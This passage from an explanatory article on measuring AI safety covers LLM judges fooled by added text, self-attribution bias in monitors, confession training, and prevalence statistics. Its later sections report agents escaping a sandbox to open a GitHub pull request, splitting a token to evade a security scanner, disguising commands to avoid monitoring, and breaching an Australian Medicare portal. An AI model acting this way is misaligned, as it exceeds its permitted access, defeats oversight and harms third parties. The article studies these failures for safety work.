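| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

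Most of the additions had little effect on most judges, but two judges, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, had specific weaknesses that were easy to exploit. Both are guard models, so a company can't assume that a model built for moderation is robust. Asking a judge more than once doesn't help much either. Taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4o-mini reduced the error rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%.

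The wording of the policy made a larger difference. Under the general instructions, a refusal followed by operational detail already counted as unsafe. With stricter instructions to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to grade only harmful content that someone could act on, the same model made about 90% fewer errors.

A false refusal arguably changes what the reply claims, not just its style, so Zhou and colleagues also counted additions that made no new claim, such as a disclaimer or a moralising remark. These changed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. Both rates are small, but they are four or five times the rate at which each judge contradicted itself.

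The errors also clustered by subject. The university preface caused Llama Guard 4 to misclassify 35% of harmful replies about privacy and none about malware. Harmful code may be easier to recognise than harmful prose, because a reassuring sentence blends into prose. The man's question about his former partner is a privacy case in ordinary prose.

A change of style can have similar effects without any attempt to deceive. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote replies in the style of a story. Human verdicts hardly changed, but the share of harmful replies missed rose by 24 percentage points for a judge called HarmBench, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. Rewriting the replies as bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. An update that made an assistant chattier could therefore make it appear safer.

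### A preference for familiar text

Judges also tend to favour models related to themselves. Awuni and colleagues tested this by holding the answers fixed and checking whether a judge from the same family as the model that wrote them rated them higher than other judges did. Comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families isn't enough, because its own family may write better answers. Support in the table is the average score per comparison, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie or for verdicts that conflicted when the order of the answers changed.

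| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 |

All four families gained roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. Under the cruder comparison, the Qwen judge would have looked heavily biased and the Yi judge hardly biased at all, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

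Familiarity, measured by the probability a judge assigns to a text, may explain much of the preference. On average, a judge gave each token from its own model family about twice the probability of a token from another family. When Awuni and colleagues added this measure to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. They present this as a correlation and don't claim that familiarity causes the preference.

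The experiment measured the general quality of answers and used models from 2024, so it doesn't show how much a safety verdict would change. In training, a bonus that applied equally to all of an assistant's answers wouldn't change which one won, but some answers are more predictable than others. If familiarity does raise scores, a judge from the assistant's own model family would favor the most predictable answer, whether or not it was the safest.

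### When a model judges what it has just done

The simplest way to check an agent is to ask it about its own work. For example, after the agent writes a patch (a proposed change to a program), the company can send a follow-up message asking how risky the patch is. This saves money because the model has already processed the conversation, but Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that it makes the model a worse judge.

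They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and compared three ways of presenting an action for rating. In a fresh context, the action appeared in the user's message as a proposal from an unnamed source. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it within one response. In the previous-turn format, the action appeared in the model's earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. A model has self-attribution bias if it rates an action more favourably in the same-turn or previous-turn format than in a fresh context.

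One evaluation used real software issues, so the team could check whether a patch worked by running the project's own tests. For patches written by GPT-5, the table gives the AUROC, which is how often a rater scored a working patch above a broken one.

| How the patch appeared | GPT-5 rating its own patches | Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's patches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | – |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |
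| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |

GPT-5 ranked about 1 in 100 pairs wrongly when it rated patches in a fresh context, and 11 in 100 when it rated them in the same turn. Rating in the same turn raised the ratings of broken patches, which most need a reliable check, more than those of working ones.

For a security test, the team planted unsafe requests, such as to run commands in an insecure way, in code comments that seemed to come from a project's maintainers. They kept the patches in which the model had complied, then asked whether each should be approved. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the format presented it as the model's own work as when the patch appeared in a fresh context.

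Some individual ratings reversed completely. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

Letting a model reason for longer didn't consistently reduce the bias. Telling it who the author was didn't explain the bias either. When the patch stayed in the user's message and only the stated author changed, a model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels can bias judges in both directions, so they may matter more in other tasks. Khullar and colleagues found a large effect only when the action appeared in the model's own part of the conversation, and mainly when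 the model had actually produced it. They infer that models recognise their own work, but they don't know how.

Ordinary tests would often miss the bias. Developers usually compare monitors on a fixed set of labeled actions taken by people or other models, and the bias is much weaker for those actions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when the format presented them as Claude's own. A developer might choose a threshold based on that result, then deploy a monitor that does much worse on its own actions. A fixed test can even suggest the opposite bias. In a test with essays the models had not written, seven of the ten models were on average harsher on an essay when the format attributed it to them.

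A proper test needs on-policy data from the monitored model. If the system updates every night, a labelled test set gradually becomes a record of what older models did, so the company would have to keep replacing it.

The tasks in these experiments were short and simple, so it's unclear how large the effect would be in an agent session lasting hours. The company can also remedy it fairly easily by copying the record into a fresh context and asking for the rating there, though this requires processing the text again.

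### Blind spots that the judge and the assistant share

Running the judge in a fresh context doesn't fill gaps in its knowledge. Suppose the assistant and its judge are copies of one model that can recognize 95 of 100 dangerous drug combinations. The company tests the judge on 100 wrong answers, one for each combination, and it catches 95. In live use, the assistant answers correctly about those 95 combinations and wrongly about the other five. The judge misses all five wrong answers, so its sensitivity falls from 95% in the test to zero in live use.

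Real cases should be less extreme. Finding a mistake can be easier than avoiding it, and the company can give the judge a drug database that the assistant didn't use. GPT-5's score of 0.99 in a fresh context shows that a model can recognise many of its own failures, at least in code. Medical advice has no equivalent of a test suite, so it is harder to measure how many errors a judge shares with the assistant.

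Adding a judge helps only as far as its mistakes differ from those of the judge already in place. If each of two judges misses a share *m* of harmful conversations, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then both miss a share

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

If *m* is 10%, two independent judges would both miss only one of the invented company's 100 harmful conversations a day. With a correlation of 0.5 they would both miss five or six, and with a correlation of 1 they would both miss 10, as many as a single judge would.

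Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels of several models agreed more closely with people and were harder to mislead than single judges, but features such as apologies still affected the judgments of even the best panels. A moderately good judge from another developer may improve a panel more than a better one from the assistant's own model family. Models from different developers can still share errors, since they learn from much of the same public text.

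### Models that report their own faults

A model may also have information about its own behaviour that an outside judge lacks. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that language models have some privileged access to information about themselves and describes several attempts to train them to report it.

At OpenAI, Joglekar and colleagues trained models to follow each main answer with a separate "confession". The researchers rewarded honest confessions separately from the task, so admitting to cheating didn't lower a model's task reward. According to *Split Personality Training*, there were few cases in which a model misbehaved and its confession failed to reveal it. A related method, self-report fine-tuning, trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models also became more likely to admit to hidden goals that researchers had given them,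 although the training hadn't covered such goals.

A model can confess only to what it can recognise. In the conversation about the former partner, the user said that the partner had moved away to avoid them, so the model could later report that it had helped to find that person. After the conversation about ibuprofen, it would have nothing to confess if it believed its answer.

The format of confessions may also encourage leniency. Khullar and colleagues count confessions among the monitoring methods that present the judged action as the model's own, and models in their experiments were lenient when actions were presented that way. Training a model to confess works against that leniency, but their results don't show how much would remain. To reward honest confessions, a developer also needs a way to tell which ones are honest. If another judge does that, its blind spots limit what the model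 learns to admit.

Joglekar and colleagues trained the weights that the model uses for its ordinary work, so the training could in theory make the model less capable. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a small set of extra weights that stay switched off while the model writes its main answer. Training the reporter therefore can't change the main answer, which means it can't make that answer more honest either.

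### How OpenAI reviews its own coding agents

OpenAI uses judges to monitor the coding agents its staff use internally. In an earlier version, GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed 99.9% of the agents' traffic, and most of the remainder came from custom or local set-ups. The judge received everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and written reasoning. The more serious cases went to people for review within 30 minutes.

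The monitor found agents that had disguised commands in another text encoding to get past monitoring, called other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI thought that most of this happened because the agents were too eager to finish the task, and it reported no cases of sabotage or scheming.

An agent's motives can be hard to infer from a record. After an automated process had asked one agent the time hundreds of times, the agent began telling the supposed user to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI attributed this more to confusion than to a serious attack, though some outside readers thought the agent might have been trying to stop the messages.

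When a company's strongest model monitors agents built on that same model, the monitor may share the agents' blind spots. OpenAI therefore ran several monitors over each session, including older models. It still preferred its strongest model as the main monitor, partly because most of the misbehaviour it saw looked like overeagerness rather than collusion. Monitoring of this kind is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

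OpenAI compared the monitor's alerts with problems that employees had reported independently, and found that the monitor had caught all of those problems and others. This is encouraging, but it is not a demanding test, because employees report only what they notice and an agent trying to hide would be harder to catch.

By October 2026 the system had more layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response, in that order. Activation probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to defeat it. It also aims to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they do. Rewarding them in training for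 avoiding alerts could create that incentive.

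## Human review of a sample

A judge can grade a million conversations a day, but the company needs people to read some of them to find out how often the judge is wrong. Staff who read only complaints, or only conversations the judge flagged, learn nothing about the rest of the traffic. In a random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the woman who was pleased with the answer about ibuprofen is as likely to be included as someone who complained. The share of harmful conversations in the sample is therefore an estimate of the share in all traffic.

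Social media companies already measure harmful content this way. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples video views, sends the videos to reviewers, and estimates what percentage of all views went to videos that break its rules. Pinterest produces a similar estimate every day, using a language model for most of the labelling. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues describe Pinterest's system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026). They found that prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, and note that some people don't report harmful content because they were looking for it.

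The measured rate of harm depends on whether the company counts messages or users. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. The rate also depends on how the company defines harm. Google warns that YouTube's rate will rise if its rules expand to cover a new type of content, and a company could lower its rate by narrowing its rules. Users have much less power to manipulate a random audit, because they can't choose which conversations end up in it.

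### Rare harms take many reviews

Suppose reviewers at the invented company read 3,000 random conversations and find nothing harmful. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. So at 95% confidence, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 harmful conversations a day, which is ten times the actual number. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/*n* after *n* reviews without a harmful case.

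At the company's actual rate of 0.01%, about three in four samples of this size would contain no harmful conversations. To bring the upper limit down to 0.01%, reviewers would have to read 30,000 conversations and find none that were harmful. To measure the rate to within a fifth of its value, they would need to find about 96 harmful conversations, which means reading about 960,000, almost the whole day's traffic. At two minutes each, that would take 32,000 hours.

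Random review is much better at measuring common problems. If 1% of answers had a milder fault, reviewers checking 3,000 answers would find about 30 faulty ones and could estimate the rate as between roughly 0.7% and 1.4%.

### Correcting the judge's count

Since a judge can read everything, the company could take the share of traffic that the judge flags and correct it for the judge's known errors. Let π be the true rate of harm, *Se* the judge's sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The judge flags harmful conversations at rate *Se* and harmless ones at rate 1 − *Sp*, so the flagged rate *f* is

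*f* = *Se* · π + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − π).

Collecting the terms in π gives *f* = π(*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + 1 − *Sp*, and therefore

π = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It requires a judge that does better than chance, meaning that *Se* + *Sp* is above 1.

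To test the correction fairly, suppose a harm is ten times as common as the one in the invented company, with a true rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 conversations a day. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1.09% of traffic, and only about 8% of those flags are correct. Putting 1.09% into the formula gives the true rate of 0.1%.

Problems arise when the company's assumptions about the judge are slightly wrong. The table shows the results if the company keeps assuming 90% and 99%.

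| Judge's actual error rates | Traffic flagged | Corrected estimate (true rate 0.1%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99% | 1.09% | 0.10% |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 99% | 1.08% | 0.09% |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99.1% | 0.99% | −0.01% |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 98.5% | 1.59% | 0.66% |

An error of ten points in sensitivity barely changes the estimate, but overestimating specificity by half a point makes it about 6.6 times too high. If specificity is a tenth of a point better than the company thinks, the estimate drops below zero. Dobi and colleagues found the same asymmetry at Pinterest. They calculate that when a violation has a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. They therefore write the judge's instructions mainly to avoid false positives, and apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches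 about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

Estimating specificity precisely takes many human labels. If people label 3,000 harmless conversations and the judge wrongly flags 30 of them, the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 98.6% to 99.4%. After correction, the estimated rate of harm could be anything from zero to 0.5%. The company would learn more by having the same people read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and count the harmful ones.

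*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition under which a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. The judge in the example meets this condition only if harm occurs in more than about 1.4% of conversations. The correction looks best when the true rate is near 50%, where a small human sample is least precise.

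In their simulations, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity graded 1,000 answers, and people labelled another 200. The usual 95% interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. On real comparisons between chatbots, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although one was on an easier benchmark. The correction removes the bias, but it may not reduce the amount of human labelling needed.

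### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. The company takes the judge's average verdict over all traffic, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. It then has people label a random sample that the judge has also graded, and adds the average difference between the human and the judge's verdicts:

estimated rate = judge's average on all traffic + average of (human − judge) on the sample.

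In the example, the judge's average is 1.09%. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about 100 that only the judge labeled harmful and one that only the human did. The average difference is (1 − 100)/10,000, or −0.99%, which brings the estimate down to 0.10%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this method is more precise than the error-rate correction for any judge that is imperfect but better than chance. The proof requires the labelled conversations to be a random sample of the traffic in question. The paper also examines a tuned version, which multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ. This weight is large for a good judge and shrinks to zero for a useless one, leaving only the average of the human labels.

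They tried the methods on three sets of 400 to 500 comparisons between chatbots, treating 10% of the human votes as known. With the error-rate correction, the 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which makes them almost uninformative. They were 35 to 44 points wide with ordinary prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with the tuned version. In simulations with a judge that was right only 60% of the time, intervals from the error-rate correction were about ten times as wide as those from the tuned version.

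These tests used true rates between 10% and 90%, and the advantages don't carry over to rare harms. The next table shows how many random human labels the example needs to estimate a true rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The figures come from the papers' variance formulas and assume unlimited judged traffic.

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---:|
| Human labels alone | 15,000 |
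| Error-rate correction | 194,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 154,000 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 14,000 |

The first two methods that use the judge do far worse than ignoring it, because the judge's false alarms outnumber the real cases and add noise. The tuned version gives the judge a weight of only 0.08 and needs about 7% fewer labels.

According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), a study that would need *n* human ratings without a judge still needs at least *n*(1 − *R*²) with one, where *R* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ones. With an *R*² of 0.7, a study that needed 200 human ratings would need only 65 if the judge rated 2,000 items. In the example above, *R*² is only 0.07, even though the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 99%.

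*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (November 2026) presents a method that chooses which items people should label as it goes. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, its interval stays valid even if a team checks it after every label and stops as soon as it is narrow enough. The method needed 616 human labels to estimate the share of misinformation in a set of headlines, compared with 742 for the best alternative. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method would work for a harm found in one conversation in a thousand.

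The error-rate correction does have the advantage that it can use a test set in which harm is more common than in live traffic. A company may build such a set, with say half the cases harmful, because random samples contain so few harmful conversations. Sensitivity and specificity measured on that set can still be right for live traffic, but the average difference between human and judge can't, because it depends on how common harm is in the set. On a half-harmful set the average difference would be +4.5%, and prediction-powered inference would estimate the rate of harm in live traffic at 5.6% instead of 0.1%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, prediction-powered inference became biased when the true rate differed between the labelled set and the traffic, but their correction did not.

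### When a calibration fails for the next model

That advantage depends on the judge making errors at the same rates on both sets. If it does, a company could measure those rates once and reuse them for every new version of its assistant. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the rates differ.

He compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3's true lead in accuracy was 4.8 percentage points. Two larger models served as judges, and the table gives each method's estimate of that lead.

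| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Error-rate correction, same calibration for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Error-rate correction, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges graded Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. With a shared calibration, the correction increased the error, and its 95% intervals excluded zero, so the wrong result looked statistically significant. Separate calibrations removed this false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. Only tuned prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead, and it overstated the lead.

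Fiedler recommends checking *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) and how much it differs between the models being compared before relying on a corrected estimate. Passing both checks doesn't guarantee that the estimate is right. On mathematics questions, the checks looked reasonable and the two models were almost level, yet the shared calibration put Gemma 3 significantly behind.

Two nightly versions of one assistant should be far more alike than Gemma and Qwen, but when harm is rare, even a small change in the judge's accuracy can badly distort the estimate. Suppose a new version adds more warnings to its medical answers, and the judge flags slightly more harmless answers as a result. If specificity slips from 99% to 98.5%, *J* falls only from 0.89 to 0.885, which would seem stable. Yet the corrected rate of harm would jump from 0.1% to 0.66%, and the company might roll back an update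 that had not increased harm. A rise in specificity could hide a real increase in harm. Prediction-powered inference with labels from the previous version would give a similarly wrong estimate of 0.6%.

### Reading flagged conversations more often

A company can avoid relying on old error rates if people read a sample of today's flagged conversations and a separate sample of the unflagged ones. The company can sample the two groups at very different rates, as long as it knows what the rates are. If reviewers read one in ten conversations from a group, each harmful one they find stands for ten harmful conversations in that group.

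In the example, the judge flags about 10,900 conversations a day, of which 900 are harmful. Reviewers who read a sample of 1,000 flagged conversations would find about 83 harmful ones. Each represents 10.9 harmful conversations among all those flagged, so the estimated total is roughly 900, with a margin of error of about 190 either way. If the judge's specificity fell overnight, it would flag more conversations and a smaller share of the flags would be correct, but the estimate would stay at around 900.

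Misses are harder to estimate in the unflagged traffic, where only 100 of about 990,000 conversations are harmful. If reviewers read 1,000 of them, each miss they find counts as 990 in the estimate. On about nine days in ten they would find none, and the estimate for the whole day would be 900. On most of the remaining days they would find one, and the estimate would be 1,890. The estimates would average the correct 1,000 over many days, but a single day's estimate is a poor guide to the number of misses. After a day with none found, the rule of three gives an upper limit of nearly 3,000 undetected harmful conversations. A month of such reviews without a miss would lower the limit to about 100 a day, but the sample would then cover thirty versions of the assistant.

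If the company stopped reading unflagged conversations, the daily figure would look much steadier, but nobody would know whether the judge was missing more problems. The judge would probably not flag the answer about ibuprofen if it made the same mistake as the assistant.

Pinterest uses a finer version of this design. Dobi and colleagues make each item's chance of selection proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score from another model, instead of dividing content into two groups. A small constant gives even the lowest-scoring content some chance of selection. The risk score is used only to choose items for the sample, never to decide whether they are violations. In production, violations were 6 to 11 times as common in these samples as in samples selected by views alone.

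Sampling can favor high-risk items too strongly. In one simulation, adding the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample heavily on high-risk items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because the sample still occasionally included violations with low scores and each one carried a very large weight.

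The same approach works when people can review only a few items. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) checks software that removes clues to race from documents used in charging decisions. The plan was for a person to read 80 of 2,081 short documents and 20 of 2,798 long ones, so each short document read stood for 26 and each long one for 140. Kim shows that review time should go where the judge agrees least with people. In one of the paper's examples, a good split between two kinds of item needed 94 human ratings, while a bad one needed 195 for the same precision. But the saving over an even split was never more than 12.9%, so a company that doesn't know where its judge is weak loses little by sampling evenly.

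### Reviewers make mistakes too

All of these methods treat the human verdict as the truth, and Lee and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. But people often disagree about safety. OpenAI found that psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's answers in serious mental health conversations agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable.

Agreement depends partly on how hard the cases are and how precise the question is. *BabelSafe* (2026) asked ten people to apply a written safety rule to answers designed to be borderline. Individual verdicts matched the dataset's label 72.6% of the time, but a language model had produced those labels, so a mismatch wasn't necessarily the reviewer's mistake. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where each person checked an answer for one named violation, pairs of people agreed 88.9% of the time. A company might therefore get more consistent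 reviews by asking "does this answer help find someone who is avoiding the user?" than by asking whether the answer is safe.

Language models can label conversations more consistently than people. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave three people and three leading models the same detailed definitions, and the models were unanimous more often in all three categories of harm. A recurring human mistake was to put a conversation in a related category, such as financial harm, without checking whether it also met the definition being applied. Models can still all be wrong in the same way, and they sometimes disagree with one another. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10% to 20% of samples.

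When a harm is rare, false alarms by human reviewers distort the measured rate just as a judge's do. If the true rate is 0.1% and reviewers wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 200, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three real cases and 15 false ones. The company can have a second person reread every conversation the first marked as harmful, here only about 18. This removes careless errors, but two people who read a vague rule the same way will make the same mistake, and the second reading can't recover anything the first reviewer missed. Before launching a measure, Pinterest compares its model's results with the majority verdict of three people.

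Reviewers are likely to miss more harmful conversations as they tire. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, someone who reads 100 a day will see a harmful one about every ten working days, and their attention will probably slip at times in between. A company can measure this by adding known harmful conversations to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Reading many flagged conversations, on the other hand, can be distressing. Dobi and colleagues cite reviewers' wellbeing as a reason to leave bulk labelling to a model.

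### What reviewers may not read and can't check

A sample is random only if reviewers are allowed to read any conversation that is drawn. By default, Anthropic's employees can't see conversations from its consumer products unless users agree to share them with feedback or staff need to review them to enforce its usage policy. A sample of those conversations would have the same selection problems as ratings and flags. Users can also allow Anthropic to use their chats to improve its models. These users are a broader group, but they are still self-selected. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* explains that the company separates their chats from their identities before any review and limits access to a small number of staff.

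Policies differ between companies and between models. Google (2026) tells Gemini app users that human reviewers may help protect users and the public even when the setting that saves their activity is off. Since June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required the company to keep prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, on every platform, to support safety work.

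If reviewers can't read some of the traffic, their estimate covers only the rest. Suppose 30% of users opt out and reviewers find harm in 0.1% of the conversations they can read. If harm is five times as common among those who opted out, the rate for all traffic is 0.22%, more than double the estimate. The man looking for his former partner would have a good reason to opt out. An automated judge might be allowed to read conversations that staff can't, but the company would have to assume that the judge makes the same errors there as in the conversations people have checked.

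Some harm is invisible even to a reviewer with full access. A generalist who reads the answer about warfarin may know no more about drug interactions than the woman who asked. To find the flaw that exposes other customers' invoices, a reviewer would have to understand the program and probably run it with two accounts. Specialists can help only if someone recognises that a case needs one, and Kim notes that expert review is expensive and slow. Like judges, reviewers also need to see the whole conversation, because signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages, as OpenAI says.

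At Pinterest, human labeling took days to weeks, while labeling by the language model takes less than 24 hours. If reviews take two weeks, a company that updates its model nightly gets results for a version that is fourteen releases old. The reviews still give a fair estimate of how much harm that version did, but the judge's error rates may have changed since then.

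## Incidents and harms discovered later

Ten days after asking about ibuprofen, the woman with the bad back goes to hospital with internal bleeding. Judges and reviewers could only predict whether the assistant's answer would cause harm, but the bleeding is actual harm. Confirmed harm is the evidence closest to what people mean by safety, and it can reveal dangers that nobody thought to include in a judge's instructions. Developers and regulators call such an event an incident, and many also use the term for serious failures that hurt nobody.

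### Why confirmed harm makes a poor reward

Confirmed cases of harm are scarce. Suppose that two of the 100 harmful answers the hypothetical company's assistant gives each day injure someone, and that the company hears about one injury in 20. It would learn of one case every ten days, or one per ten million conversations.

Most people who follow bad advice also come to no harm. Suppose the answer about ibuprofen leads to serious bleeding in one in 1,000 of the people who get it. If the reward for a conversation is 0 when an injury follows and 1 otherwise, the dangerous answer gets an average reward of 0.999, and a safe answer gets 1. Even if the company heard of every injury immediately, it would need about 3,000 of these conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Meanwhile, training would reward the dangerous answer each time the user wasn't injured.

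The cause of an injury is often uncertain too. Warfarin can cause bleeding by itself. If adding ibuprofen multiplies the risk by *R*, the combination causes (*R* − 1)/*R* of the bleeds among people who take both. If ibuprofen doubles the risk, half of those bleeds would have happened anyway. If three in ten of those people would have taken ibuprofen whatever the assistant told them, the assistant's answer accounts for only about 35% of the bleeds.

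To turn cases into a rate, the company also needs to know how many people were exposed. It can count conversations, but it doesn't know how many users take warfarin or how many acted on the answer. Ten reported bleeds could come from a thousand such people or from a million. If reports double after an update, the answers may have got worse, the product may have gained users, or a newspaper may have written about the problem.

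A company can use an incident to find out which answers are dangerous. For example, once a pharmacist confirms that the system's advice about a drug was wrong, the company can penalise that advice wherever it appears, even where it harmed no one. But first someone has to notice and report the harm, investigators have to work out what happened and which version of the system gave the advice, and developers have to write a test or a training example.

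### How OpenAI turned failures into tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes that process for an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI tested the model and gave a limited group of staff monitored access to it. The model then behaved in ways the tests had missed.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, but the contest rules called for a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and opened the pull request. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

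In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them when the program ran. Its comments to the user stated that the aim was to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also looked for causes and found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. Training the model to retain them helped it behave well for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that reviewed the whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time, and could pause a session and alert the user. According to OpenAI, doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

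Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated every miss as low severity. It didn't publish the numbers. One of the misses was a command to kill every process on its machine that the model had permission to stop, which did nothing only because it timed out. That rating seems to depend partly on luck, and a company that rates near misses by their outcome may leave out some of its best test cases.

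The replay is good evidence that the safeguards work against known failures, but it can't show how well they would work against new ones. A company also has to keep some variations of each incident out of training. If the same example is used for both training and testing, a pass may only mean that the model has learned that example.

Alerts need checking before they are used in training. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* explains that a flag means an agent's actions need review and doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions.

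### Finding the version responsible

The doctor who treats the woman's bleeding may never learn that an AI assistant advised her. If her complaint does reach the company, staff have to find the conversation and identify the checkpoint, safety filter and standing instructions in use that day. For an agent, they also need its stored notes and whatever its tools returned. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, staff won't be able to find the conversation when a complaint arrives in the sixth week.

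Staff who have a saved copy of the checkpoint can ask the question again, but they have to ask it many times. If the checkpoint gives the dangerous answer once in 50 attempts on average, staff who ask 20 times have about a two in three chance of missing it, while those who ask 150 times have about a 95% chance of seeing it.

They can then ask other checkpoints the same question. Suppose the dangerous answer appears 20 times in 1,000 attempts with the checkpoint the woman used, 19 times with the one from the night before, and twice with one from a week earlier. The last update before her conversation probably didn't introduce the fault, so rolling it back wouldn't help. Staff should look at the updates from earlier that week and check whether today's version still gives the answer.

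Some harms can't be attributed to any single version of the system. If the system is updated every night, a man who becomes delusional over six weeks of daily conversations would have talked to about 40 versions, each of which also read some of what earlier ones had written.

An agent's actions are harder to reproduce. OpenAI notes that its replays might not repeat the misbehaviour, because of randomness and because it couldn't rebuild the original environment perfectly. When an agent has broken into somebody else's system, the owner will normally fix the weakness, so investigators then have to rely on the logs.

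### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

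| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---:|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists | 88 |
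| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office | 92 |

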